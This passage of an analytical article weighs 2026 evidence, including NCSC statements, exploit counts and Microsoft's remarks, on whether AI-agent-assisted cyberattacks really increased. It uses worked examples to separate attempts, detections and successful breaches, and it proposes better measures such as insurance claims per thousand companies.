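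Most of the evidence for 2026 is officials' observations. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "the real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point, experts still saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

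These statements are compatible because the NCSC's later statement was about attacks that use AI, which can multiply while the total number of attacks stays the same. Counts of exploited flaws are also mixed. Google's total has risen in 2026, while Rapid7's had fallen slightly by the second quarter. There is no annual total for losses yet because 2026 is not over, and published accounts of agent attacks seldom estimate the cost of the damage.

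### What would show a real rise

A rise in detected agent attacks may only mean that existing attackers have changed tools. Microsoft says established groups use ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. If a group that broke into 50 companies a year by hand now breaks into the same 50 with an agent, the number of successful agent attacks rises from zero to 50, but the number of victims does not change.

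Attempts can also grow faster than successes. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 5% succeed, giving 50 successes. If agents raise the number of attempts to 5,000 but only 1% succeed because many of the targets are unsuitable, there are still 50 successes. Reported attempts can grow even faster than actual attempts if defenders detect a larger share of them. If defenders noticed 20% of the first 1,000 attempts and 60% of the later 5,000, because agents are easy to detect and investigators know what to look for, reported attempts would rise from 200 to 3,000.

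Incident counts can also understate the number of successful attacks. If an agent steals data without being noticed, nobody reports the theft, so a flat count would not prove that successful attacks had stayed flat.

A real rise in successful attacks would appear most clearly in confirmed breaches among a fixed group of organisations, whether or not investigators found signs of AI. For example, insurers could count claims per thousand insured companies and compare companies with and without basic protections. If the NCSC is right about basic protections, nearly all of the increase should fall on the companies without them. A rise in claims among companies that patch within days would support the view that speed has changed the threat.

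Losses per company would show whether the additional breaches did serious harm, and victims per criminal group would show whether agents let the same people attack more targets. Regulators that require companies to report breaches could supply some of these figures, if their reporting rules stay the same from year to year. Verizon's next report may come too early to answer the question. If it covers the same months as the last one, its data will end in October 2026 and include only about two months of the rise the NCSC has described.
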